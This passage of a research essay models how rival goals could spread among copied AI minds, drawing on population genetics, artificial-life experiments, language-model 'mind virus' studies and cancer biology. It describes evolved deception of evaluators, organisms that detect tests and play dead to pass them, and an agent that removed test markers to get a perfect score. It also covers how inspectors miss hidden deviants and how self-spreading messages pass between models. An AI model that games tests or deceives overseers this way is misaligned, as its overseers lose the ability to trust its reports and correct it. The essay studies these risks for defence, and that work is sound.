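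Geneticists use a rule of thumb called Haldane's formula to estimate the chance that the line escapes this early danger. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the probability that a single new variant eventually takes over as about 2s/ρ², where s is the variant's advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. For the random copying just described, ρ² is about 1, so a variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked the rule by simulating a population of 250,000 and introducing a single favoured variant 200,000 times for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small and diverged from it as s increased, since a probability can't exceed 1.

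For digital minds, the variance ρ² depends on how the operators choose what to copy. Suppose they delete nine minds in ten each generation and make ten copies of every survivor, as a severe version of Shulman's training programme might. The variance is then 9, and the deviant's chance falls to about 0.2%. But if every mind leaves at least one copy, chance can't eliminate the deviant.

Copying in batches could also undo the protection. If an operator makes 100 copies of a deviant mind at once, and each copy's line survives or dies out independently, the chance that at least one line survives is about 87%.

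Even if each deviant has only a 2% chance of starting a lasting line, a large population will produce such lines often. A project that makes a billion copies per generation, with one deviation per million copyings, produces 1,000 new deviants each generation, and about 20 of them start lasting lines. With a million copies per generation, a lasting line appears about once in 50 generations. With a thousand, it appears about once in 50,000 generations, which is long enough for the project to finish its work.

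In the population of a billion, the rival goal could start from nothing and reach half the minds in about 930 generations, rather than the 1,390 in the table, because new deviants keep joining the old ones. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect. It gives every deviation the full 1% advantage, but most changes in what a mind wants probably wouldn't help it get copied.

### Adding inspectors

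Suppose the project employs inspectors who find and delete a fraction d of the deviants in every generation. The number of deviants relative to loyal minds is then multiplied each generation by

(1 + s)(1 − d).

If this number is below 1, existing lines of deviants shrink. When deviants have a 1% advantage, the inspectors need to catch only about 1% of them per generation for this to happen.

Catching more than about 1% of deviants each generation keeps their number down. If the share caught, d, is 11%, the number of deviants is multiplied by 1.01 × 0.89 = 0.899 each generation, a loss of about a tenth. New deviants appear at a rate of one per million copyings. Losses and new deviants balance when the deviant share is one in a million divided by 0.101, or about one in 100,000. A billion minds would then include about 10,000 deviants at any time.

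If the inspectors caught half the deviants in each generation, about 2,000 would remain. Even with perfect inspectors, about 1,000 new deviants would appear in every generation, and only more faithful copying could reduce that number.

If the inspectors also wrongly delete a fraction e of the loyal minds, the deviants' share of the population falls only when (1 + s)(1 − d) is less than 1 − e, where s is the deviants' growth advantage and d is the fraction of them deleted. A panicky project that deletes loyal minds almost as often as disloyal ones can therefore catch many deviants without reducing their share.

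This calculation is weak because it gives every deviant the same chance of being caught. Suppose one deviation in a thousand produces a mind that the inspectors can't recognise. For that mind d is zero, so its line grows by 1% per generation, as if there were no inspectors. Such minds would reach half the population in about 1,620 generations, compared with 930 without any policing. Inspectors who can recognise 99.9% of deviations would therefore delay the takeover by about 690 generations, or 29 days if a generation lasts an hour.

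### Eigen's error threshold

In the cases so far, the loyal minds' share of the population has shrunk because their rivals leave more copies. Their share can also shrink even when they leave more copies than their rivals, if too many of those copies fail to inherit the shared goal. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this effect in 1971, and *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it with a model of only two types.

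The first type has fitness w₁, and a fraction μ₁ of its offspring mutate into the second type. The second has a lower fitness, w₂, and a fraction μ₂ of its offspring die from mutations. Each type therefore has a replacement rate, which is the number of offspring that are still of the parent's type. The first type persists only if

w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

The error threshold is the mutation rate at which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Policing succeeds when the same inequality holds, with deletion by the inspectors in place of death by mutation.

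Suppose loyal minds leave 5% more copies than minds that have lost the malaria goal, because they are better at the work. The loyal type survives only if fewer than about 4.8% of its copies lose the goal. If 3% lose it, the loyal type replaces itself at a rate of 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.02 and survives. If 10% lose it, the rate is 0.945 and the goal disappears, even though the minds that hold it are still the best workers in the project.

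Bull and colleagues stress that a population can continue to thrive without its fittest type after crossing the threshold, so what biologists call an error catastrophe is different from extinction. The fittest type becomes steadily rarer as the mutation rate approaches the threshold, rather than disappearing suddenly. In the malaria project, the data centres would stay busy and the minds productive, but fewer and fewer minds would work on malaria for its own sake. There is no strict threshold if some mutants turn back into the original type, and restarting some copies from the original file would have that effect.

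In Eigen's work on long genomes, the threshold limits how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. A similar limit could apply to complicated goals. Suppose each part of a goal has a one in a thousand chance of being lost in copying, and a mind that loses any part also loses its 5% advantage. The goal could then have at most 48 parts and survive. "End malaria" might outlast "end malaria, without deceiving any government, and with the consent of the people you treat". The exact limit is unreliable, since *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that the threshold's position, and even its existence, depends on how fit the various mutants are.

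A project that copies files exactly is far from such a limit, but one that retrains its minds every generation, or passes on the goal in rewritten notes, could be much closer.

### Minds that design their successors

In these models, copies deviate by accident, but advanced AI systems might design their successors. Harris replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend on its code, and no later program is the same as an earlier one. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's successors receive.

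Immediate fitness is a poor guide to long-run success in this model. Suppose program A doubles its computing power in the first generation, but its descendants grow by only 10% per generation. Program B doesn't grow in the first generation, but it designs successors that grow by 20% per generation. B's descendants overtake A's in the ninth generation. Harris measures long-run growth with the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which all of a program's descendants together multiply per generation. It is 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B. Formally, if Zₙ(t) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program n has after t generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of the t-th root of Zₙ(t) as t grows. A descendant's exponent can equal its ancestor's but never exceed it, because the ancestor's total includes everything the descendant produces.

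Average fitness can also fall in the model. If z in the Price equation is fitness and copies exactly resemble their parents, the second term vanishes and average fitness can only rise, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. But when programs design their successors, the second term can be large and negative. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs a single successor less fit than itself, so there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can fall to zero.

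Harris then proves that a condition he calls η-locking restores the guarantee. Under this condition, every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can produce only locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Without an upper limit, a large fraction of the population can be unfit at any time.

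This complicates Shulman's proposal, because his stored minds are very nearly locked copies. Storing a mind keeps its goal from changing. But if operators store many different minds and let computing power determine which ones run, locking makes selection between lineages more reliable, because a successful rival can no longer lose its advantage through a badly designed successor. Exact copying protects the malaria goal only if the project locks the loyal minds and nobody locks a fitter rival. The theorem covers only the very long run, so it gives no estimate of how many generations selection would take.

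Harris uses the same result to study deception. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Under locking, total fitness converges on its maximum. Because the parts are independent, this happens only if both reach their maximum, so evolution selects for programs that are both as capable and as deceptive as possible.

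Harris's model depends heavily on the assumption that deception simply adds to fitness. If evaluators often catch deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception lowers fitness and evolution removes it. If planning a deception uses effort that would otherwise go into the job, deception and job performance aren't independent, and the most deceptive program may not be the fittest. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving evaluators, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The model also leaves out communication, coalitions and programs that borrow code from each other.

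### When helping others pays

A loyal mind uses some of its resources for something other than copying itself, so loyal minds seem bound to become less common. Lo and Zhao ask when such behaviour could survive, using a model of human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. In each generation, an AI instance can use a fraction c of its resources to serve humans or use everything to replicate itself. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance in a lineage at once. The instances then need restoring, and humans may favour those that have helped them.

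General gratitude from humans isn't enough to give loyal digital minds an advantage over disloyal ones. If helpful instances make humanity richer and humans then restore all AI systems alike, the selfish lineages share the benefit without giving up anything to help. The same would be true in the malaria project, since a healthier world may be good for every digital mind, loyal or not.

Helping survives if it works as insurance. A lineage made up entirely of selfish instances grows fastest in normal times but may die in the first shock if humans refuse to restore it, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has some of each kind. If humans provide only restoration, selection favours a helpful share of

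p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + h)/(2q − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. Here p is the probability of a shock per AI generation, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of what humans can provide. Humans restore a helpful instance with probability q and a selfish one with probability 1 − q, so q measures how accurately they direct their help.

This example assumes that shocks occur in 2% of generations and that helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If humans are perfectly accurate and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of instances help at any time. That share falls to about 8% when humans are 90% accurate, and to zero when their accuracy is below about 86%. It is also zero, regardless of human accuracy, once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

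Rewards in normal times work better than rescue after shocks. If the extra reward that helpful instances can expect makes up for the output they lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. If helpful instances are identified with 90% accuracy and helping reduces an instance's output by 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of its normal output would be enough.

Lo and Zhao also describe how these conditions could fail over time. A lineage may use fewer resources by investing in its own repair. A growing AI population may need more help than humans can give. People who check which systems deserve help take on a burden that others avoid, so checking may die out among humans as well.

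Punishment has limits too. In one worked case, humans reduce the copying of instances they judge to be selfish but make mistakes 10% of the time. Helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, faking help uses 15%, and escaping human control uses 20%. Helpful instances do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Openly selfish instances do better below that range, and fakers do better above it because, unlike helpful instances, they don't risk being punished by mistake.

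The effects of human control can fade so slowly after it ends that early figures are misleading. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation (50 AI generations), even though it was falling toward long-run levels of between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to those levels.

Even if some helpful instances survive selection, their share may be too small for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of plausible parameter values and found a sufficient share in only 2.4% of them. The figure was 36.4% when rewards were worth 20% of an instance's normal output. They chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities of human survival. The results do show how much depends on the rewards, which people could change.

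### Where the biology stops fitting

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao's companion paper, models a population whose environment has suddenly changed, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss in growth. This falls to 22 generations if the others can learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. It falls to 6.2 if each generation also tries out a new variant before learning.

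Those figures suggest that a useful behaviour could spread through a population of digital minds much faster than the calculations above allow, but that needn't help a rival goal. In the model, learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them. Suppose the mind that loves computing power succeeds because it bargains well. If the loyal minds learn its bargaining skills without coming to love computing power, its advantage disappears and its goal stops spreading. A rival goal keeps its advantage only if loyal minds can't or won't imitate whatever makes its holders successful.

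The 1,390 generations in the table are how long a rare goal takes to become common. Redesign can also spread a goal in a single generation. If developers retrain the stored mind and accidentally change its goal, every new copy will have the changed goal. This is value drift without selection between goals, and inspectors who look for minds that differ from the rest would not detect it.

Faster search also makes a bad measure more dangerous. Lo and Zhao consider agents whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, and prove that trying more variants only brings them to that behaviour sooner. They cite an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for imaginary tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. In their model, the right behaviour is the one that is best for growth, and natural selection eventually restores it if some individuals have kept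 it, though this may take a long time. In the malaria project, the same process would favour whatever gets minds copied, whether or not it helps end malaria.

The biggest gap is in the inputs, since nobody has measured the copying advantage of any final goal in a population of digital minds, or how often a copy acquires a new final goal that its own copies inherit. Nobody knows what fraction of the minds with new goals inspectors would recognise, especially among those with a reason to hide. Lo and Zhao's model has a similar problem with shocks, because there is no record of the kind of shared failure it requires.

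The time a rival goal takes to spread depends much more on the size of its advantage than on the deviation rate. If the true deviation rate is a thousand times lower than one in a million, a lasting line with a 1% advantage still appears about once in 50 generations in a population of a billion, and its goal needs only about 690 more generations to reach half the minds than it would at the higher rate. If the true advantage is 0.1% rather than 1%, spreading from one in a million minds to half of them takes ten times as long.

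## Whether selfish replicators arise without being designed

The calculations so far assumed that a rival goal already existed. But a project that continually copies minds and memories might also produce rivals by accident. A selfish replicator is anything that spreads because it is good at getting copied, whether or not it helps the system that copies it. Nobody in the malaria project would design one, but biologists and computer scientists have seen selfish replicators appear in test tubes and in software without anyone designing most of them.

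### An RNA that stopped making viruses

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) tested what would happen to RNA molecules that only had to multiply quickly. They put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria into a mixture that copies RNA. In nature, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers supplied the enzyme, so the RNA in the test tube needed only the parts that the enzyme recognises.

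Researchers let viral RNA replicate for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into fresh ingredients and started again. They did this 74 times, shortening the interval in stages to five minutes, so molecules that finished copying sooner contributed more to each sample. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast. The shorter length accounts for about a sixfold gain, and faster synthesis for the remaining factor of 2.6.

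The viral RNA could already replicate, so this experiment didn't create a replicator. The RNA lost its other functions during the experiment, and its original function disappeared long before the molecule stopped shrinking.

A digital mind's goal would be harder to lose in this way. The discarded RNA made up most of the molecule, so losing it saved a lot of copying time. A goal may be a tiny part of a mind's file, as Shulman argued about his space probes, so deleting it would save almost no time. Acting on the goal takes much longer than copying it, and selection for fast copying could still remove that work.

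### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program, the "ancestor", which was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. Every program received a share of processor time. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made many errors. It also introduced a small error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copied.

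A program could write only to its own block of memory and to a block reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run instructions anywhere, and parasites exploited this.

To reproduce, the ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and calculates its length from their positions. It reserves a block of memory of that length, then searches for the marker of its copying routine and runs the routine, which copies the program one instruction at a time. In one case that Ray traced, a single error turned the copying routine's marker into an end marker, so the altered program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced an offspring of that length, without the copying routine.

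That offspring can't reproduce alone, but its search for a copying routine extends a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory. If a normal program is close enough, the offspring finds that program's routine and uses it to copy itself. This doesn't directly harm the host, because the parasite uses its own processor time. But the parasite tends to win the competition for memory because it has only 45 instructions to copy. Such parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

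Parasites couldn't eliminate their hosts, because when hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to find a copying routine and the system deleted them for their errors. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again. Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it.

Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control passed to more of the hyper-parasite's code instead of returning to the parasite. That code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite, and the ordinary parasites were driven to extinction.

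The hyper-parasites' descendants were closely related, and some evolved to cooperate. These programs, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only beside similar programs, with which they passed control back and forth. Cheaters of 27 instructions then evolved, which sat between the cooperating programs and captured control as it passed. As in André and Nolfi's robots, close ancestry didn't protect cooperation once different variants could benefit from it.

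Parasites may also make a population more varied. Ray switched off mutation and ran 20 host program sizes together, and only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated this with a parasite, 15 host sizes and the parasite remained after 35 million. This is a single comparison, but it suggests parasites could harm a population whose members need to stay alike.

Tierra's smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. As in the test tube, programs grew shorter when something else did part of their copying.

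### A note that lives off a copying service

A similar parasite could arise among digital minds if they share a service that copies what they have learned. Suppose every mind on the malaria project writes notes before it shuts down, and the project gives every new mind the notes that earlier minds marked as important. The service uses computing power, but it is worth having because most notes help.

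One mind writes a muddled note on how to label files, and adds that successors must always mark the note as important. The next minds read it and mark it, so the project passes it on again. After enough rounds every mind has the note, although it has never helped fight malaria. Like the 45-instruction program, the note can't copy itself and depends on a service that others maintain.

The note could spread through the whole project without making its carriers more numerous. If the operators copied every mind at the same rate, a census of lineages would show no selection even as the note spread. Restarting the minds from their original file wouldn't remove the note as long as new minds read the shared notes. A habit could spread in the same way if minds learn by imitating each other's recorded work.

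Most such notes would only waste space and attention. But a mind can read only a limited amount, so notes compete for its attention, and a note that changes what its readers care about could spread in the same way.

### Organisms that played dead

The project might try to test notes and minds before copying them. An experiment that went wrong in Avida, another world of self-copying programs, shows how selection can defeat such a test. Avida's programs, called organisms, get more processor time if they perform small calculations, so the ones that calculate reproduce faster.

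*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. He changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could reproduce faster afterwards.

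Mutants that happened to copy slowly during the test survived, and the others didn't. This required no intelligence or awareness of being tested, and it supports Müller and colleagues' warning about judging systems by their visible behaviour.

Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The malaria project could similarly count how many copies each lineage and each note receives. Even a mind that can mislead an interviewer can't easily hide its descendants from a complete record of copying. But fast copying wouldn't show that a lineage or note is selfish, because good ideas also spread quickly.

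### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida started with a program that someone had written to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In their main programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. While running, the joined programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and the researchers set no reward for any kind of program.

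Self-copying programs took over a simulated soup of programs within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and switching off random mutation made little difference. They were rarely present from the start, since only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a working replicator. Planted replicators often failed to take over that quickly, partly because other programs can destroy a lone replicator before it spreads.

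The outcome also depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within about 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the researchers could write had 60 bytes, and in a modified version it had 25. No replicators arose in either version, even after billions of executions, though planted ones often took over. The researchers suspect that replicators arise easily only where very short ones are possible.

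*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel with much earlier simulations by Nils Barricelli, in which self-copying structures also emerged from simple interactions.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises individual replicators, so they could tell when one first appeared as well as when it took over. To find one, they had to test about 5 million programs on average in the soup, compared with 29 million completely random programs, or 450,000 random programs if about half the bytes were instructions. When they restricted how programs could combine pieces of each other's code, replicators still appeared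 but didn't take over.

In a language that allows short replicators, chance alone will eventually produce one, and its surroundings determine whether it spreads. A designer has far more control over those surroundings than over whether a replicator appears.

### When the programs have work to do

The soup had no purpose that replicators could displace, but Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added one in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a mathematical function to calculate. A program that gave the right answers had a better chance of interacting with others, but could reproduce only if it also evolved a way to copy itself.

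The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation. As they spread, the population could calculate fewer functions. Replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying later replaced them, partly because mutations were less likely to break the shorter copying code. A single program could now both copy itself and calculate, and the number of functions the population could calculate recovered and kept rising. When the researchers removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, a different copying method evolved, though more slowly.

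In a few runs, programs also evolved to distinguish the test from the interaction. One value in the processor was usually above zero during tests and always zero otherwise, and some programs used it to stop early in tests, where a long running time counted against them. Stopping early was harmless, but it relied on the same ability to recognize a test as the trick that defeated Ofria.

The experiment is fairly encouraging for the malaria project. Useful work survived because it gave programs more chances to copy themselves. Programs also solved more of the harder problems in a version where the system copied them exactly instead of letting them copy themselves. But checking whether a mind still cares about malaria is much harder than checking the answer to a calculation, which a researcher can do instantly.

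### Text that spreads between language models

Language models sometimes treat text written by other models as instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread this way. They used artificial selection to produce messages that carried a belief or goal and encouraged readers to pass it on. They tested these messages in small teams of agents and in chains of brief meetings, after which each agent kept only its files.

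Some messages lasted through chains of ten meetings. In several chains, the original belief faded or changed, but the message kept spreading just as well. As with Spiegelman's RNA, the part that got the message copied survived, and the rest could disappear.

Harmful messages spread less readily than harmless ones, and the most advanced models tended to be more resistant. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present. Their rule of thumb implies that a message that convinces one agent in 20 will tend to spread if each agent carrying it meets more than 20 others. A million copied minds working on malaria would therefore be more exposed if they talked constantly than if each worked alone.

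Copies of one mind may also be unusually vulnerable because they would lack the variety found among different models. In these tests, the same harmful message spread among some models and failed completely with others.

Agents pass on an idea less reliably than they remember it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents kept a planted belief in memory almost without loss but reproduced it in only about two thirds of the new documents they wrote.

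Researchers deliberately created these messages, so the experiments don't show that such messages arise unprompted. Ordinary chatbot use provides some evidence on that question. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas whose users posted short texts online that could bring out similar personas in other conversations. Lopez traced almost all of the personas to ChatGPT, but users fairly often moved them to other models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases, the persona and its user began a project, such as spreading more of these texts. Nobody appears to have designed the personas to spread.

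A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. That may well be their motive, but text that arouses sympathy still gets copied for that reason. A bigger weakness is that these reports show copying, but not that some versions spread at the expense of others because of what they contained. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, starts to address this by considering what the biology of parasites would predict about the personas.

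Personas can also pass into new models through training data. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became famous in 2023, and people wrote a lot about it. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how researchers can call up a version of Sydney in later models simply by telling them they are Sydney. This version may not closely match the original, because the models also learned from what other people wrote about Sydney.

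### Permissions that a designer could withhold

Programs in *Computational Life* could overwrite one another, which few real systems would permit. Tierra, another artificial world, forbade this, but parasites still evolved because they could run their neighbours' copying routines. A project that stops its minds from altering each other therefore also needs to control who can request copies and what goes into them.

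The replicators in these worlds were also tiny. Random changes usually break working code, as they did in Hintze's experiment, so Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate them better. He also used a simulated computer, partly so that nothing that evolved there could run elsewhere. A random error in a malaria mind is very unlikely to produce a program that can copy whole minds.

Text is much less fragile, because a language model can usually follow a reworded instruction. A note can therefore vary from copy to copy and still work, and it is small enough to fit in any shared file. If selfish replicators arise by accident among digital minds, they are more likely to be notes and habits than the minds themselves.

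Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest existing counterpart to AI systems that reproduce without supervision. He points out that virus writers and defenders have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The cycles in Tierra fit this pattern. But self-spreading notes could set back the malaria goal without killing any host, because minds full of them would keep running with less attention for malaria.

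The project could filter out notes that demand to be passed on. The filter would miss notes that spread because minds find them moving or reassuring, and the project could hardly ban every note that its minds like to share.

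## How bodies restrain rogue cells, and why they sometimes fail

An animal's body is the best-studied population of copies with a shared interest. All its cells descend from a single fertilised egg, and almost none can leave descendants that outlast the body, so their genes reach the next generation only if the body survives and reproduces. According to *How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016), a person's cells have copied their DNA about 30 trillion times by adulthood, and each time could have introduced a mutation that leads to cancer. Yet most people reach old age without dying of it.

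### Evolution inside one body

In 1976 Peter Nowell described cancer as evolution among the cells of a body. In his model, as *Genetic and Non-Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cancer Evolution* explains, a tumour begins when one normal cell acquires a mutation that lets it outgrow its neighbours. Its descendants, called a clone, may also be genetically unstable, so further mutations create new variants among them. Most variants die out, while the fastest-growing one takes over and mutates in turn. Some cells may eventually invade other tissues and spread through the body.

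This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Selection among cells favours faster growth now, even though the tumour usually kills the body it lives in and all the tumour's cells with it.

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) identified five rules of cooperation that cancer cells break. It calls breaking a rule "cheating" if doing so gives the cell an advantage, without implying that the cell has a strategy. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) added a sixth, that cells stay close together. Each rule has a rough counterpart in the malaria project.

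| Cooperating cells | Cancer cells | A rogue malaria mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing | Makes copies without permission |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive | Avoids deletion |
| Specialise in a job | Lose their specialisation | Stops working on malaria |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Divert the blood supply | Takes other teams' computing power |
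| Maintain the tissue around them | Break it down | Corrupts shared records |
| Stay with their neighbours | Invade and spread | Moves to outside computers |

Breaking either of the first two rules increases the number of cells, which can produce a visible lump. Breaking any of the next three alters how cells work or use resources. Aktipis and colleagues found both kinds of cheating in every report of cancer or cancer-like growth they reviewed, including those in seaweeds. A project would therefore need to check what its copies were doing as well as count them.

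### The body's defences

Bodies strictly suppress division in most cells other than stem cells, their immediate descendants, and cells in a few tissues that regenerate well, such as the liver. Naked mole rat cells are unusually prone to stop dividing when they touch their neighbours. Aktipis and colleagues reported in 2015 that more than 380 post-mortem examinations of laboratory mole rats had found no malignant tumours.

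Cells also repair their DNA, which reduces the variation that selection can act on. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, describe evidence that unusually good repair helps bowhead whales avoid cancer. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, studied gut-lining cells from 16 species and found that longer-lived mammals accumulate mutations more slowly. Human cells gained an average of 47 single-letter changes to their DNA per year, while mouse cells gained 796. Mice live much shorter lives, so their lifetime totals differ much less from ours. Across all 16 species, lifetime totals varied only about threefold, although body mass varied about 40,000-fold.

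A damaged cell may also kill itself. The gene TP53 helps trigger this response, and mutations that disable it are common in many cancers.

If a dangerous cell survives, other cells may remove it. Maley and colleagues suggest that bodies evolved immune systems partly because their cells can't get away from cheaters. Ordinary cells also help in the mouse pancreas and gut, where they push out neighbours with a cancer-promoting mutation in the gene Ras, according to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*. But competition between neighbours can also harm the body, because some other mutations turn cells into "supercompetitors" that eliminate normal cells.

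Finally, the structure of a tissue can confine a mutant. The gut lining consists of tiny pits called crypts, each maintained by a few stem cells. A mutant stem cell may take over its own crypt but have trouble spreading to others. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that if crypts compete as units, the evolving population is several orders of magnitude smaller and its generations are longer. The malaria project could divide its minds into small teams and copy only whole teams. A mind that took computing power from its teammates would then gain little if doing so made its team perform worse.

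These defences are much stronger together. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous only if four safeguards fail, and each fails independently in one cell in a thousand. All four will fail in one cell in a trillion, so a body with 30 trillion cells should contain about 30 such cells. A fifth, equally reliable safeguard reduces the expected number to 0.03. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and five digital inspectors restored from the same file might all miss the same fault.

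### Peto's paradox

If every cell has the same small chance of becoming malignant, larger animals should get far more cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, writes an animal's risk as

1 − (1 − p)^C,

where C is its number of cells and p is the chance that any one of them becomes malignant. Suppose the risk for a person is 30%. A mouse, with about a thousandth as many cells, should have a risk of about 0.04%, and an elephant, with about 100 times as many cells as a person, should be virtually certain to get cancer.

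In 1977 Richard Peto pointed out that people don't get vastly more cancer than mice, despite having about 1,000 times as many cells and living 30 times as long. *Chromosome-level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long-lived mammals* cites an estimate that cancer kills 4.81% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people, though elephants are much larger.

Extra copies of TP53 may be part of the reason. In *TP53 copy number expansion*, Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) found 20 copies in the African elephant, made up of the original gene and 19 altered duplicates. At least some of the duplicates are active and make elephant cells more likely to kill themselves after DNA damage. Cells from other species also responded more strongly to damage when the researchers added duplicates to them. The number of copies increased as the elephants' ancestors grew larger. This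 is only a correlation, but combined with the cell experiments, it makes a fairly good case that the duplicates helped.

Recent surveys disagree about whether large species get slightly more cancer than small ones. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used zoo records for 110,148 animals from 191 species, including post-mortem findings for 11,840 of them. Its model predicts that cancer kills 3.82% of animals in a species weighing 1 kg and 2.86% in one weighing 1,024 kg, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species. Malignant tumours were more common in heavier species, but only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy.

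Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) also found more cancer in larger species, in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto had claimed only that the increase was far smaller than expected from the number of cells, not that there was none. Simons makes the same point with Butler and colleagues' figures, in which the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to 7% while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If risk followed the formula above, 3,000 times as many cells would raise a 2.5% risk to near certainty.

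Compton and colleagues are right about this, and the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Butler and colleagues also concluded that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger. By their estimate, an Asian elephant has about as much cancer as they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. It is uncertain how much cancer still increases with body size, if at all. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several of these datasets in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though many species had too few records for precise estimates. The studies that Compton and colleagues cite found benign or malignant tumours in about 41% of Asian elephants.

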